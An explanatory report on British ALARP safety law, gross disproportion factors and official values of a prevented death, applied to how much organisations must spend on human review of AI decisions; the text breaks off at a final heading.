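# Safety-regulation benchmarks for spending on human review of AI decisions: ALARP, gross disproportion and the value of a statistical life

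## What does the law mean by "as low as reasonably practicable"?

Hospitals, banks and public authorities use AI systems to make or recommend decisions about individual people, and many pay staff to check some of those decisions. Checking prevents some harm but costs money, which raises the question of how much an organisation must spend on it. British safety law has dealt with the same kind of question about pit props, machine guards and chemical plants for more than seventy years. It requires organisations to take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk the precaution removes. The risk that remains once an organisation has taken every required precaution is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

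Human review means that a person examines an AI system's decision in a single case and has the power to change it. Watching monthly error statistics does not count. The review rate is the share of the system's decisions that receive human review. The detection rate is the share of wrong decisions under review that the reviewer notices and corrects. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a year and 500 of them are wrong. If staff review 2,000 cases at random, the review rate is 20%, and they will see about 100 of the wrong decisions. If they correct 60 of those, the detection rate is 60%, and review has corrected 12% of all the errors. That 12% is the review rate multiplied by the detection rate, so a high review rate adds little safety when reviewers approve almost everything they see.

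### Edwards v National Coal Board

The legal test comes from a case about a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when material fell from its side and killed him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape civil liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to do so. The National Coal Board argued that the side of the road had looked firm and that its defect was hidden. It also argued that if it had to support this road, it would have to support every road in every mine, which would cost far too much.

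The Court of Appeal decided against the Board in 1949, and safety lawyers still use the wording of Lord Justice Asquith's judgment. He held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". If there is a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice, the owner has a defence. Asquith added that the owner has to weigh the two before the accident.

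The Board had made no computation. Its officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support, according to a case summary from a social-care advice body, CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017). The Board's argument about supporting every road in every mine also failed, because the question was which roads needed support.

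The principles that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main regulator of workplace safety, sets out for its inspectors are similar. Even where a measure would cost too much across a whole system, HSE expects the dutyholder (the person or organisation with the safety duty) to ask whether it is reasonably practicable in particular places where the risk is high or the cost is low. If the same principle were applied to AI, an organisation that proved that reviewing every decision would be far too expensive would still have to consider separately whether to review the riskiest ones.

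The test is easy to write down. Let C be the cost of a precaution, B the money value of the harm it prevents, and D a number greater than one, the disproportion factor. The dutyholder must take the precaution unless

C > D × B.

An ordinary cost-benefit test sets D at one. A precaution that costs £150,000 and prevents £100,000 worth of harm fails that test, yet ALARP may well require it. Asquith gave no value for D, and HSE has declined to lay down a formula for it, so its size is disputed. HSE's guide for new staff, *ALARP "at a glance"*, gives two examples that can be settled without a number. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

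When weighing the risk against the sacrifice, HSE counts harm that the dutyholder could reasonably foresee and could prevent or mitigate. It assesses the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the worker most exposed to the hazard, and may need several such people to cover everyone at risk. The sacrifice is the cost of installing, running and maintaining the precaution, plus any output lost as a direct result, minus any savings the precaution brings. For human review, the sacrifice would include reviewers' wages and the cost of slower decisions, minus any savings from catching mistakes early.

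The dutyholder's ability to pay is irrelevant. A struggling company faces the same test as a rich one, and neither can avoid a precaution by arguing that its cost would make a project unprofitable. This matters for AI because the case for automating a decision often rests on needing fewer staff. The calculation includes the reviewers' wages but not the damage those wages do to the business case.

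### The duties in the 1974 Act

*Edwards* concerned civil liability in mines. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 attached the same qualification to general duties across British workplaces. Section 2 covers an employer's duty to its employees and section 3 its duty to third parties, both "so far as is reasonably practicable" (the safety practitioners' magazine SHP, 2023). Employers who breach these duties can face criminal penalties (Elliott and Appleby, *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*).

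Section 3 is the more relevant of the two for AI decisions, since the person at risk is usually a patient, a passenger or a passer-by rather than a member of staff. But the Act protects health, safety and welfare at work and the public's health and safety, so it does not address harms such as a wrongly refused loan. For many AI decisions, the ALARP test can therefore only serve as a benchmark, not as a legal requirement.

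Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), an organisation accused of failing to do something so far as is reasonably practicable must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. This is unusual in criminal law, and an MP, Mr Skeet, asked the government to put the onus on the prosecution instead. Harold Walker refused on behalf of the Secretary of State for Employment. His reason, recorded in Hansard's *Health and safety breaches proof*, was that defendants will already have considered what means are practicable as part of their statutory duty. This fits *Edwards*, which expects the organisation to do the weighing in advance. An organisation that has not done so will have little evidence to show the court, even if it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

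Risk specialists use the abbreviation ALARP, while the phrase in the Act is "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE treats the two as interchangeable except in formal legal documents, which must use the statutory words. The courts decide whether a dutyholder has complied, so HSE's reading is not binding. HSE notes that the courts have given little guidance beyond *Edwards*.

### The tolerability framework

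Weighing cost against risk would, on its own, let a very dangerous activity continue if making it safer were very expensive. HSE addresses this with its tolerability framework, which it developed for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended to workplace hazards generally in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The framework divides risks into three regions. The figures below are yearly risks of death for one individual.

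| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless changes reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million | Expects a proper risk assessment, every precaution short of gross disproportion, and periodic checks that the risk is still ALARP |
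| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Does not usually ask for more, but the dutyholder must still take any reasonably practicable precaution |

The stricter upper limit for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. HSE added a separate criterion for societal risk, the risk of a single event harming many people. For a major industrial site, it proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE presented all of these figures as guidelines to be read with common sense, and they are not in the Act. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard of tolerability.

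The framework combines three older ways of regulating risk, because HSE thought each inadequate alone. A rule that gives everyone a right to some level of protection tends to produce decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Pure cost-benefit comparison sets no ceiling on the risk that one person may have to bear. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology ignores cost. HSE's example was a furniture maker who would have to keep the workshop as clean as a medicines factory. The framework therefore sets an upper boundary to protect individuals, relies mainly on comparing cost with risk below it, and applies good practice throughout.

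HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite" in practice. In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing). The second rate is higher, but still only about a thirteenth of the limit for workers. These are industry averages, so they could hide a small group of workers in much greater danger. Still, they suggest that most arguments about safety spending fall in the middle region, where no fixed number settles them. Even if few people would call an AI system intolerable, its operator may still have a lot to justify about human review of its decisions.

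A few hazards fall in the unacceptable region. HSE gives the example of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose manufacture and use Britain banned because exposure to it is so hard to control. The regulator can also act on a hazard whose average risk is low. Gas incidents killed about 1 in 1,510,000 people a year in the late 1990s, which is below the "broadly acceptable" line, but HSE still pursued landlords because some were skipping cheap safety checks on heaters and endangering their tenants.

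### Good practice first, calculation last

In most cases HSE judges whether a dutyholder has done enough by comparing its precautions with relevant good practice, rather than by calculating costs and benefits. Relevant good practice means the established precautions that HSE accepts as the normal way to control that risk. The most authoritative sources are legislation, Approved Codes of Practice and government guidance. HSE may also accept the work of standards bodies, or guidance that a trade or professional association has agreed. A dutyholder who wants to do something different must show that it controls the risk at least as well.

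Relying on good practice saves a lot of effort, because the people who settled it have already weighed risk against cost. The dutyholder still has the legal duty but need not repeat the exercise for each everyday hazard. Relying on good practice also makes the requirements rather rigid. If it calls for a guard on a machine, HSE expects the guard to be there however briefly anyone uses the machine.

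HSE warns that common practice, even when universal in an industry, may not reduce risks far enough. A high standard at a few employers does not bind the others until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. For example, if every hospital reviewed one in a hundred of its AI system's scan readings, that rate could still be too low. If one hospital reviewed them all, the others would not have to do the same for that reason alone.

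Good practice may not cover every risk, and HSE names complex situations and new technologies as the likely gaps. In these cases, the dutyholder should follow existing good practice as far as it applies, then ask what more would reduce the risk. The dutyholder is presumed to take those further measures, subject to a comparison of the risk and the sacrifice. Common sense is often enough for this comparison: a cheap measure that removes a large risk is required, but a very expensive one that barely changes the risk is not.

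HSE turns to formal cost-benefit analysis, which converts the sacrifice and the reduction in risk into money, only where the answer is still unclear. The result is one consideration among several. Public concern about a hazard may also count, for example, and the estimates used in the analysis may be poor.

When several options pass the test, HSE expects the dutyholder to choose the option, or combination of options, that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost, even if a cheaper one also passes. Suppose that reviewing a tenth of an AI system's decisions and reviewing half of them would both pass, and that reviewing half would prevent more harm. On this approach the organisation should review half.

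AI decisions will often fall into the gap that HSE describes. Where nobody with authority has settled how many decisions people should check, or how carefully, the organisation has no standard review rate to copy and has to work from first principles. A calculated minimum is then the best available tool, although it is the one the regulator uses last. If an accepted code of practice on human review appeared for some type of system, inspectors would normally start from the code.

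### Limits, "as far as possible" and ALARA

An organisation that meets a fixed risk limit can stop there, but ALARP requires it to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The two can work together. Under the rules HSE described in 2001, employers had to keep exposure to certain hazardous substances within a set maximum, and then reduce it as far below that maximum as was reasonably practicable. Suppose an AI rule capped the rate of harmful errors at 1%. An operator with a rate of 0.8% would comply even without reviewers. Under ALARP, it would still have to consider whether reviewers could remove some of the remaining errors at a cost that was not grossly disproportionate.

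The opposite mistake is to read ALARP as "as far as possible". HSE lists this among the fallacies about ALARP that its staff should avoid, along with the belief that a risk which is ALARP will never cause an accident. Somebody could always add one more barrier, but the law requires it only if the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Some harm will happen even when the dutyholder has done everything the law requires, so a death after an AI error would not by itself prove that the review rate was too low. Some safety regulations are stricter, and impose absolute duties or require what is "practicable" rather than "reasonably practicable".

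The last related standard is ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", which applies to radiation doses. Its international wording includes economic and social factors but doesn't mention gross disproportion, so a regulator could read it as giving cost and benefit equal weight. In Britain the difference largely disappears, because HSE applies the same gross disproportion test to ALARA duties as to ALARP. The difference may remain in other countries, so a spending figure taken from their radiation rules could lack the extra weight that *Edwards* gave to safety in the British test.

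## How is a money value put on a prevented death, and can it be trusted?

To compare the cost of a precaution with D × B, a dutyholder has to express B, the harm it prevents, in money. When the harm is death, the usual starting point is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people will pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut:

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk.

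*The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) gives an example. A road improvement reduces the risk of death over the coming year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, who would pay an average of £20 each for it. The group would pay £2 million in total, and the improvement would prevent one death on average, so the value of preventing one death is £2 million. Dividing £20 by 1/100,000 gives the same figure.

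British officials call their figure the value of a prevented fatality (VPF). The transport department's version adds two smaller items to willingness to pay: medical and ambulance costs, and the output the victim would have produced beyond their own consumption. Jones-Lee and Spackman suspect that the second is close to zero, since people consume more than they produce in childhood and retirement.

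Each person in the example has paid £20 to be slightly safer. None of them has agreed to die for £2 million, and most would refuse any sum in exchange for certain death. Nobody knows whose life the improvement will save. If the risks are independent, there is about a 37% chance that nobody in the group would have died that year even without it. Wolff's *What is the value of preventing a fatality?* describes the official position as being that the figure is the combined value of removing a small risk from a very large number of people, not society's price for a life. A lifeboat crew doesn't turn back once the search for a missing sailor has cost £2 million. The formula stops working when the risk to each person is large, which matters for rare disasters.

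Many AI errors fit the statistical case fairly well. A system that sorts thousands of patients by urgency exposes each to a small risk, and nobody can say beforehand which patient it will misclassify.

### Wages for dangerous jobs

One way to estimate what people will pay for safety is to look at the extra wages employers must offer for dangerous jobs. Economists collect data on workers' wages, the death rates in their occupations or industries, and other things that affect pay, such as education and experience. They then estimate how much more a worker earns when the death rate is higher and everything else is the same. Suppose workers with an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death earn £300 a year more than similar workers in safer jobs. Dividing £300 by 1/10,000 gives a VSL of £3 million.

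Wage studies have the advantage of using real choices with real money. But Britain's transport department decided against them in 1980, when it was looking for a value to use in road projects. Jones-Lee and Spackman list several reasons. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and unions may set wages more than the market does. The effect of danger on pay is hard to separate from other influences. Wage data also provide no information about people who chose safe jobs or have no paid job, and the rate at which workers trade safety for pay may not apply to roads. The last objection also applies to AI decisions, because a patient whose scan an AI system reads has not accepted the risk in return for higher pay.

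### Asking people directly

The alternative is a survey. Interviewers describe a risk, offer a precaution that would reduce it by a stated amount, and ask respondents for the most they would pay. The researchers divide each answer by the risk reduction and average the results.

The department tried this in 1982 with a national sample of 1,103 people. It asked them to imagine a coach journey abroad with an 8 in 100,000 risk of death, and to say how much extra they would pay for a coach that cut the risk by 4 in 100,000 or by 7 in 100,000. It also asked about a car safety feature that cut a yearly risk of 10 in 100,000 by 2 or by 5. The mean values of a prevented death ranged from £1.21 million to £2.21 million in 1982 prices, and the medians from £500,000 to £1.24 million. The department's existing figure, based mainly on lost output, was about £140,000.

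Leaving aside people who would pay nothing, more than a third of the sample gave the same amount for both sizes of risk reduction. Economists call this scope insensitivity, and it is a serious problem because the VSL then depends on which risk reduction the researcher asks about. Someone who would pay £50 to cut a risk by 2 in 100,000 has a VSL of £2.5 million, but if the same person would pay £50 to cut it by 5 in 100,000, the VSL is £1 million.

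The department asked one of its economists, M. Q. Dalvi, to review the evidence. He calculated a value of about £890,000 in 1985 prices from the medians but recommended £500,000 in 1987 prices, which the department adopted in 1988. His main reason was that a higher figure would change the balance between safety and faster traffic in road appraisals. This is an odd reason, since the exercise was meant to find out what balance the public wanted.

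Later surveys were also insensitive to the size of the risk reduction. In 1991, respondents offered only about 20% more for a risk reduction three times as large. In 1995 and 1996, researchers held focus groups before the interviews so that people could think the questions through, but found the same pattern. When they then asked about numbers of local accidents instead of personal risks, the insensitivity became slightly worse.

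### The 167 interviews behind the British figure

Carthy, Chilton and colleagues concluded that people struggle to trade money directly against a tiny risk of death, so in *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation* (1998) they broke the trade into easier steps and "chained" the answers together. Members of the team interviewed 167 people in Newcastle, York, Brighton and Bangor in late 1997. Jones-Lee and Spackman describe the procedure in detail.

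The first step was to put a price on a temporary road injury. The card shown to respondents described two weeks in hospital with slight to moderate pain, then gradually easing discomfort and full recovery after 18 months. Interviewers asked how much the respondent would pay for an immediate and complete cure, and how much compensation would make up for suffering the injury. The mean answers were £5,258 for the cure and £33,746 for the compensation.

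Under standard economic theory, the rate at which the person would trade money against the risk of this injury lies between the two answers. The exact rate depends on their "utility function", a curve describing how much less each extra pound is worth to someone as they get richer. For a person who gave the mean answers, the common curves give a rate of about £10,516, twice the willingness to pay.

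The second step compared the injury with death. Respondents imagined that a road accident had left them with an injury that would kill them if untreated, and chose between two treatments. Treatment A carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of death and left survivors with the 18-month injury. Treatment B carried a higher risk of death, p, but restored survivors to normal health within days. Interviewers used cards with blacked-out squares to find the value of p at which the respondent could not choose between the treatments.

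If a is how bad the injury is and d is how bad death is, a respondent who is indifferent between the treatments satisfies

0.001d + 0.999a = pd,

which rearranges to

d ÷ a = 0.999 ÷ (p − 0.001).

The mean value of p was 0.041, which makes death about 25 times as bad as the injury. Multiplying by £10,516 gives about £263,000.

That is far below the official figure because the researchers had to calculate a value for each respondent and then average the results, and very cautious people raise that average a lot. For example, if a respondent with the same £10,516 rate would accept a risk of only 2 in 1,000 under treatment B, their answers imply a value of £10.5 million.

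In the actual sample, the mean was £2.98 million with one curve and £2.74 million with another, while the medians were only £460,000 and £370,000. One person's answers implied a value above £235 million and another's a value above £15 million. When the researchers removed these two people, the means fell to £1.26 million and £1.03 million. They had already left out sixteen respondents who would accept no extra risk of death, an answer that, taken literally, implies an infinite value.

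Two further curves gave £0.92 million and £1.55 million. The researchers considered the means and the medians, added about £65,000 for output and medical costs, and advised that any figure from £0.75 million to £1.25 million in 1997 prices would fit the evidence. The department chose the midpoint, £1 million, which was about 10% above the figure it already used. Removing two people from the sample had more than halved the mean, so the £1 million depends at least as much on how unusual answers were judged as on the answers themselves.

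### The official figures

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, using estimates for 2024/25. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost and £570,000 covers financial costs such as lost production, health care and administration. HSE warns that the estimates are quite uncertain and recommends checking whether a conclusion still holds when the estimates change.

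HSE also estimates that the employer bears £111,200 of the cost of a fatal accident, about a twentieth of the total. An employer that weighed a precaution only against its own losses would therefore spend far too little, even before any disproportion factor is applied.

Old figures stay in use for a long time. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* still lists £1,336,800 per death in 2003 prices, doubled for deaths from cancer. In its worked example, a chemical plant with 25 years of operation remaining has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people. Multiplying these figures by the 2003 value gives a benefit of £6,684 for preventing the deaths. With the 2024/25 value, the same calculation gives £11,320.

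| Body | Value of preventing one death | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | £2,264,000 | 2025 prices |
| UK Department for Transport | £1.83 million | Published July 2016 |
| US Department of Transportation | $13.2 million | 2023 prices |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $7.4 million | 2006 prices |

The Department for Transport figure comes from the University of Bristol's *Research review shows that safety is valued too low*. The department raises its value each year in line with inflation and income per head, so the 2016 figure is lower than the one it uses now. EPA also adjusts its 2006 base value before using it, and inflation alone would take that value above $11 million in 2023 prices.

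At about $1.30 to the pound, the US Department of Transportation's value is roughly £10 million, between four and five times HSE's. Higher American incomes explain part of the gap. Income per head is about two-thirds higher in the United States at market exchange rates. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, adjusting for this would raise HSE's value to about £3.8 million, and most of the gap would remain.

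Much of the rest comes from differences in method. The US Department of Transportation relies on wage studies, and most of the studies behind EPA's value are also wage studies. British officials relied on surveys and twice interpreted the results cautiously. Dalvi discounted the 1982 results, and the British department gave weight to the low medians in 1997. If it had used the untrimmed 1997 means, the British figure would have been almost three times as high.

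The wage studies may err in the other direction, making the average published value too high. An estimate that workers accept more danger for less pay looks like a mistake, so researchers are less likely to report it and journals are less likely to publish it. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles, in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?* (2012), calculated that correcting for this publication bias cuts the average value from wage studies by 70–80%. A cut of that size would reduce the US Department of Transportation's figure to about £2–3 million, close to HSE's.

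W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who has produced many of the American wage estimates, disputed such a large correction in *The role of publication selection bias in estimates of the value of a statistical life* (2015). Many older studies used poor data on how dangerous each job was. Viscusi found that studies using the US government's later census of fatal injuries at work gave higher values after correction, and that their margins of error included the values American agencies use. The US Department of Transportation draws on these newer studies, so the full 70–80% cut is probably too large for its figure. Publication bias is still a reason not to assume that the American value is right just because it uses real wages.

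### The attack on the British survey

Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, is the best-known critic of the British figure. He and G. J. Vaughan argued in *Testing the validity of the "value of a prevented fatality"* that the figure has no basis in evidence. At least eight government agencies use the figure, according to the University of Bristol's *Fatal flaws in UK Government's price of a life*.

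The main objection concerns a consistency check in the 1997 interviews. Respondents also said what they would pay to avoid a milder injury, and what compensation they would want for it. This injury meant two or three days in hospital and full recovery within three or four months. They then considered a treatment for the milder injury which, if it failed, would leave them with the 18-month injury. The researchers could therefore estimate the money value of the 18-month injury either from the direct questions about it or by scaling up the value of the milder injury using the answers about the risky treatment.

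The two routes should lead to the same value, but Thomas and Vaughan (2015), in *Pitfalls in the application of utility functions*, report that the results were very different and barely correlated. They quote Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2015), who ran the survey and acknowledged "a definite and seemingly systematic divergence" between the two estimates in *Response to 'Testing the validity of the "value of prevented fatality"'*. Thomas and Vaughan consider this enough to invalidate the method.

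But Jones-Lee and Spackman had reported the problem before that exchange, and they drew a milder conclusion. Before the researchers removed fifteen extreme answers, the longer route gave a mean value for a prevented death about eight times as high as the direct route. Afterwards, the gap was 60–70%. Jones-Lee and Spackman thought errors had probably built up along the longer route, and the recommendation to the department used only the direct one.

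This weakens the charge somewhat. The official figure doesn't depend on the milder injury, so the failed check doesn't affect its calculation. But the failure does undermine the assumption that respondents had stable preferences for the interviewers to discover. If the same person's answers imply very different values depending on the route, the direct route isn't right merely because it is shorter. The longer route gave higher values, so the check gives no reason to think the official figure is too high.

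Thomas and Vaughan also objected to the curves used in the survey, which assume that people would pay less to avoid an injury than they would accept in compensation for it. In about 30% of cases, respondents would pay at least as much, and the curves then break down or imply a taste for risk. For the other respondents, Thomas and Vaughan used some of the curves to work backwards from the answers to each person's wealth. The resulting sums were so small that the survey team agreed they were "ridiculously low".

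Two of those authors, Jones-Lee and Loomes, published a further defence in 2015. According to Thomas and Vaughan, they argued that a different kind of curve can represent people who would pay as much as they would accept. They also argued that it is a mistake to deduce anyone's wealth from the answers, because a curve may apply only above some threshold of wealth, with a second curve applying below it.

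Thomas and Vaughan replied that joining two curves creates an unrealistic kink, as though a person started caring about money only at the threshold. They added that neither point affected the divergence between the two routes, which Jones-Lee and Loomes had not disputed.

The threshold defence has some merit, because a curve that describes how someone would trade a few thousand pounds against an injury need not describe how they would choose if they were destitute. But the critics have the stronger argument on the divergence.

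The two sides agree more than the tone of their papers suggests. Two of the survey's authors later took part in a review for HSE. In that review, *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues accept that the British figure comes from a very small and dated survey, and they recommend a new one. They would still chain the questions, but advise intensive piloting because chaining may magnify the vagueness of people's preferences. They also want more research on how respondents arrive at their answers.

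### The J-value

Thomas's preferred alternative is the J-value ("J" for judgement), which does not require surveying the public. He and his colleagues introduced it in 2006 to compare the cost of a safety measure with the life expectancy it adds. Thomas and Waddington (2019), in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, explain that it uses a life-quality index, which rises with both life expectancy and income. The most it is reasonable to spend is the amount at which the gain from longer life exactly offsets the loss of income. J is the actual cost divided by that maximum, so a measure with a J above one costs too much.

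A simplified index shows the mechanism. Let X be life expectancy, G yearly income, and ε a number between zero and one that measures how quickly extra income loses its worth. The index is

Q = X × G^(1−ε).

For small changes, Q stays the same when the percentage loss of income equals the percentage gain in life expectancy divided by (1 − ε). Suppose a precaution adds 0.01% to the life expectancy of people who earn £30,000 a year, and ε is 0.8. They could give up 0.05% of their income, or £15 a year, without lowering Q. The precaution would pass with a J-value of 0.8 if it cost each of them £12 a year, but fail with a J-value of 2 if it cost £30.

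The method can lead to more safety spending or less. A multi-university project on nuclear accidents used the J-value and two other techniques. The results from all three suggested that governments should use mass relocation sparingly, if at all, even after an accident as severe as Chernobyl.

Michael Spackman reviewed the approach for HSE in NERA Economic Consulting's *Review of the J-value literature* (2009). He later called it much less plausible than the established valuation methods. In 2017, Jones-Lee and Chilton objected that a given gain in life expectancy can come from a small cut in risk now or a larger one decades away, and that people may not value these equally. Thomas and Waddington quote and answer this objection.

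In their example, a 40-year-old has a risk of death of about 14 in 10,000 in the coming year, and will have a yearly risk of about 660 in 10,000 at age 80. Halving the risk at 80 would add about six times as much to the person's life expectancy as halving this year's risk, even allowing for the chance of dying before 80. The person might still prefer to halve this year's risk.

Thomas and Waddington reply that this compares two very different precautions. The risk cut at age 80 is at least forty times the size of the cut at age 40, so it would normally cost much more, and the J-value takes that cost into account. If the two cuts were the same size, the method would favour the one at 40, which by their formula adds about 7.5 times as much life expectancy.

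This answers the suggestion that the method neglects the present, but it does not settle the underlying disagreement. Someone may care when a danger arises, or how frightening it is, as well as how many years of life it is expected to take. The J-value deliberately leaves out such preferences. Choosing to count only income and expected years of life is an ethical judgement, even though the J-value's supporters call the method objective and its income and mortality data are measurable.

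The rival figures also vary widely. The London Economic reported £8.59 million per prevented death from Thomas's alternative system, whereas the University of Bristol's summary of the review by Thomas and Waddington suggested £16–22 million. All are well above the official British value, and the lowest is close to the American values. An organisation deciding how much human review to pay for could reasonably run its calculation at both HSE's £2.264 million and £10 million. If the decision is the same at both values, the organisation doesn't have to settle this dispute.

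### Income and age

Willingness to pay rises with income, so applying the method literally would set a higher value on the lives of the rich. British officials don't vary the value by income among people alive at the same time, but they do adjust it as average income changes over the years. The transport department assumes that when average income rises by 10%, the value of a prevented death also rises by 10%.

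The figure should arguably vary between people when they pay for their own protection. If a safety rule raises fares on a bus route used mostly by poor people, a value taken from richer passengers could make the poorer ones pay for more safety than they want. This argument fails when somebody else pays. If a hospital valued errors according to its patients' incomes, it would review AI decisions less carefully in poor districts, and the patients there would not receive the savings.

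The single figure also has a technical defence. Jones-Lee and Spackman note that an analyst may apply distributional weights, which count a pound as worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. The Treasury recommends counting a pound as worth half as much to someone with twice the wealth. If willingness to pay doubles when income doubles, this weighting cancels the increase and everybody gets the same value.

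PolicyBristol (2018) objected that using one value for all ages makes a future day of an old person's life worth much more than a future day of a young person's. Thomas and Waddington use life tables in which a 40-year-old can expect another 42 years and an 80-year-old another nine. Spread over those years, HSE's value of £2.264 million comes to about £54,000 a year at 40 and £254,000 a year at 80.

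A fixed value per year of life has the opposite problem. The Treasury guidance cited in Chilton and colleagues' scoping study gives a figure of £60,000 a year. At that rate, before discounting later years, preventing a death is worth about £2.5 million at age 40 but only £535,000 at 80. Many people would reject the idea that an 80-year-old's death matters about a fifth as much as a 40-year-old's.

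Chilton and colleagues point out that a constant value per death and a constant value per year of life cannot both hold across projects that protect people of different ages. They expect the value of a life year itself to vary with age, and they want a new survey to sample enough people in each age group to find out how. In the meantime, an organisation whose AI system mainly serves older patients can change the calculated benefit of review fourfold just by switching from one measure to the other. It should choose the measure before seeing the result, and say which one it used. (Quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, extend the same approach to illness and disability.)

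### What EPA decided in January 2026

EPA recently stopped putting a money value on some deaths, although the decision was narrower than some headlines suggested. In an economic analysis released on 12 January 2026 with a final rule on emissions from new gas-burning turbines, the agency announced that it would no longer monetise the health benefits of reducing two pollutants, ozone and fine particulate matter (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). EPA had previously calculated a dollar value that included avoided premature deaths and illnesses such as asthma attacks (Jacobo, *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution*, 2026).

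An internal email described in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) stated that the same language would apply to all proposals from EPA's Office of Air and Radiation, not just those on turbines. The change may not be permanent. In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2026), EPA said it would keep quantifying emissions until it is "confident enough in the modeling" to value the effects again. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) likewise describes a halt while the agency considers other techniques. None of these accounts reports that EPA has lowered or abolished its VSL, but the agency has promised to quantify tonnes of pollution, not deaths.

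EPA's reason was that its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision", as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026). It argued that the health effects had become more uncertain as emissions fell. Critics object in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the methods had passed peer review and that EPA had used them for decades.

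Even if EPA is right about the uncertainty, leaving the benefit blank is a poor response. HSE's values are uncertain too, and HSE tells analysts to test a range of them. If a regulator gives a dollar figure for the cost of a rule but not for the lives it saves, readers may treat the benefit as zero. This would be even more harmful in an ALARP calculation, because zero multiplied by any disproportion factor is still zero.

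## How much larger than the benefit must a cost be before it is "grossly" disproportionate?

A dutyholder who has put a money value on the harm a precaution prevents still needs the other number in the ALARP test, the disproportion factor. Dividing both sides of the inequality C > D × B by the benefit shows what this number does. A dutyholder may refuse a precaution only if

C ÷ B > D.

Suppose a precaution costs £600,000 and prevents £200,000 worth of harm, a ratio of 3. The dutyholder may refuse it if D is 2 but must take it if D is 5. Inspectors of major-hazard sites calculate the same ratio by dividing the cost of the precaution by the number of deaths it should prevent, then dividing the result by the VPF. A precaution that costs £10 million per prevented death has a ratio of about 4.4 at HSE's current VPF of £2.264 million.

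Neither the courts nor HSE has fixed the disproportion factor (D), so inspectors must judge each case. *CBA to demonstrate ALARP* (Goodfellow, 2025), a presentation for pipeline operators, calls the British guidance "not totally clear" on what counts as gross disproportion.

### The Sizewell B figures

The best-known numbers come from HSE's submission to the 1987 inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station. HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it proposed 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. HSE's nuclear inspectors took these figures as their starting point, and its inspectors of chemical plants and other such sites adopted similar ones. HSE lists the figures in its guidance as rules of thumb, without deriving them.

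HSE's documents differ on whether 10 is a ceiling. In its cost-benefit checklist, HSE describes a factor above 10 as unlikely. But in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for its Hazardous Installations Directorate (HID), it gives a factor of "at least 10" where a risk is about to become unacceptable. Rushton (2006), a specialist inspector in that directorate, told pipeline operators in *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* that the factor was rarely above about 30.

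*Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), by the engineering consultancy Arup, compares the factors that various organisations use. The table lists some of them alongside HSE's.

| Who uses or proposed it | Type of risk | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, Sizewell B inquiry | Workers | Up to 3 |
| HSE, Sizewell B inquiry | Public, low risk | 2 |
| HSE, Sizewell B inquiry | Public, high risk | 10 |
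| HSE, major-hazard sites | Close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly at least 2 |
| HSE, major-hazard sites | On the edge of unacceptable | At least 10 |
| A British high-speed railway | All | 3 |
| A Canadian mainline railway | All | 3 to 8 |
| A British energy company | Rises with individual risk | 1 to 100 |

Comparing these factors can mislead, because some organisations give safety extra weight by raising the value they place on preventing a death instead. Arup found that Ireland's mainline railway triples that value for accidents where the railway has the main duty of care. It halves the value when the victim was acting illegally. HSE similarly doubles the value for cancer deaths. A dutyholder who combined a tripled value with a factor of 10 would in effect be applying a factor of 30 to the original value.

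### Why the factor rises with the risk

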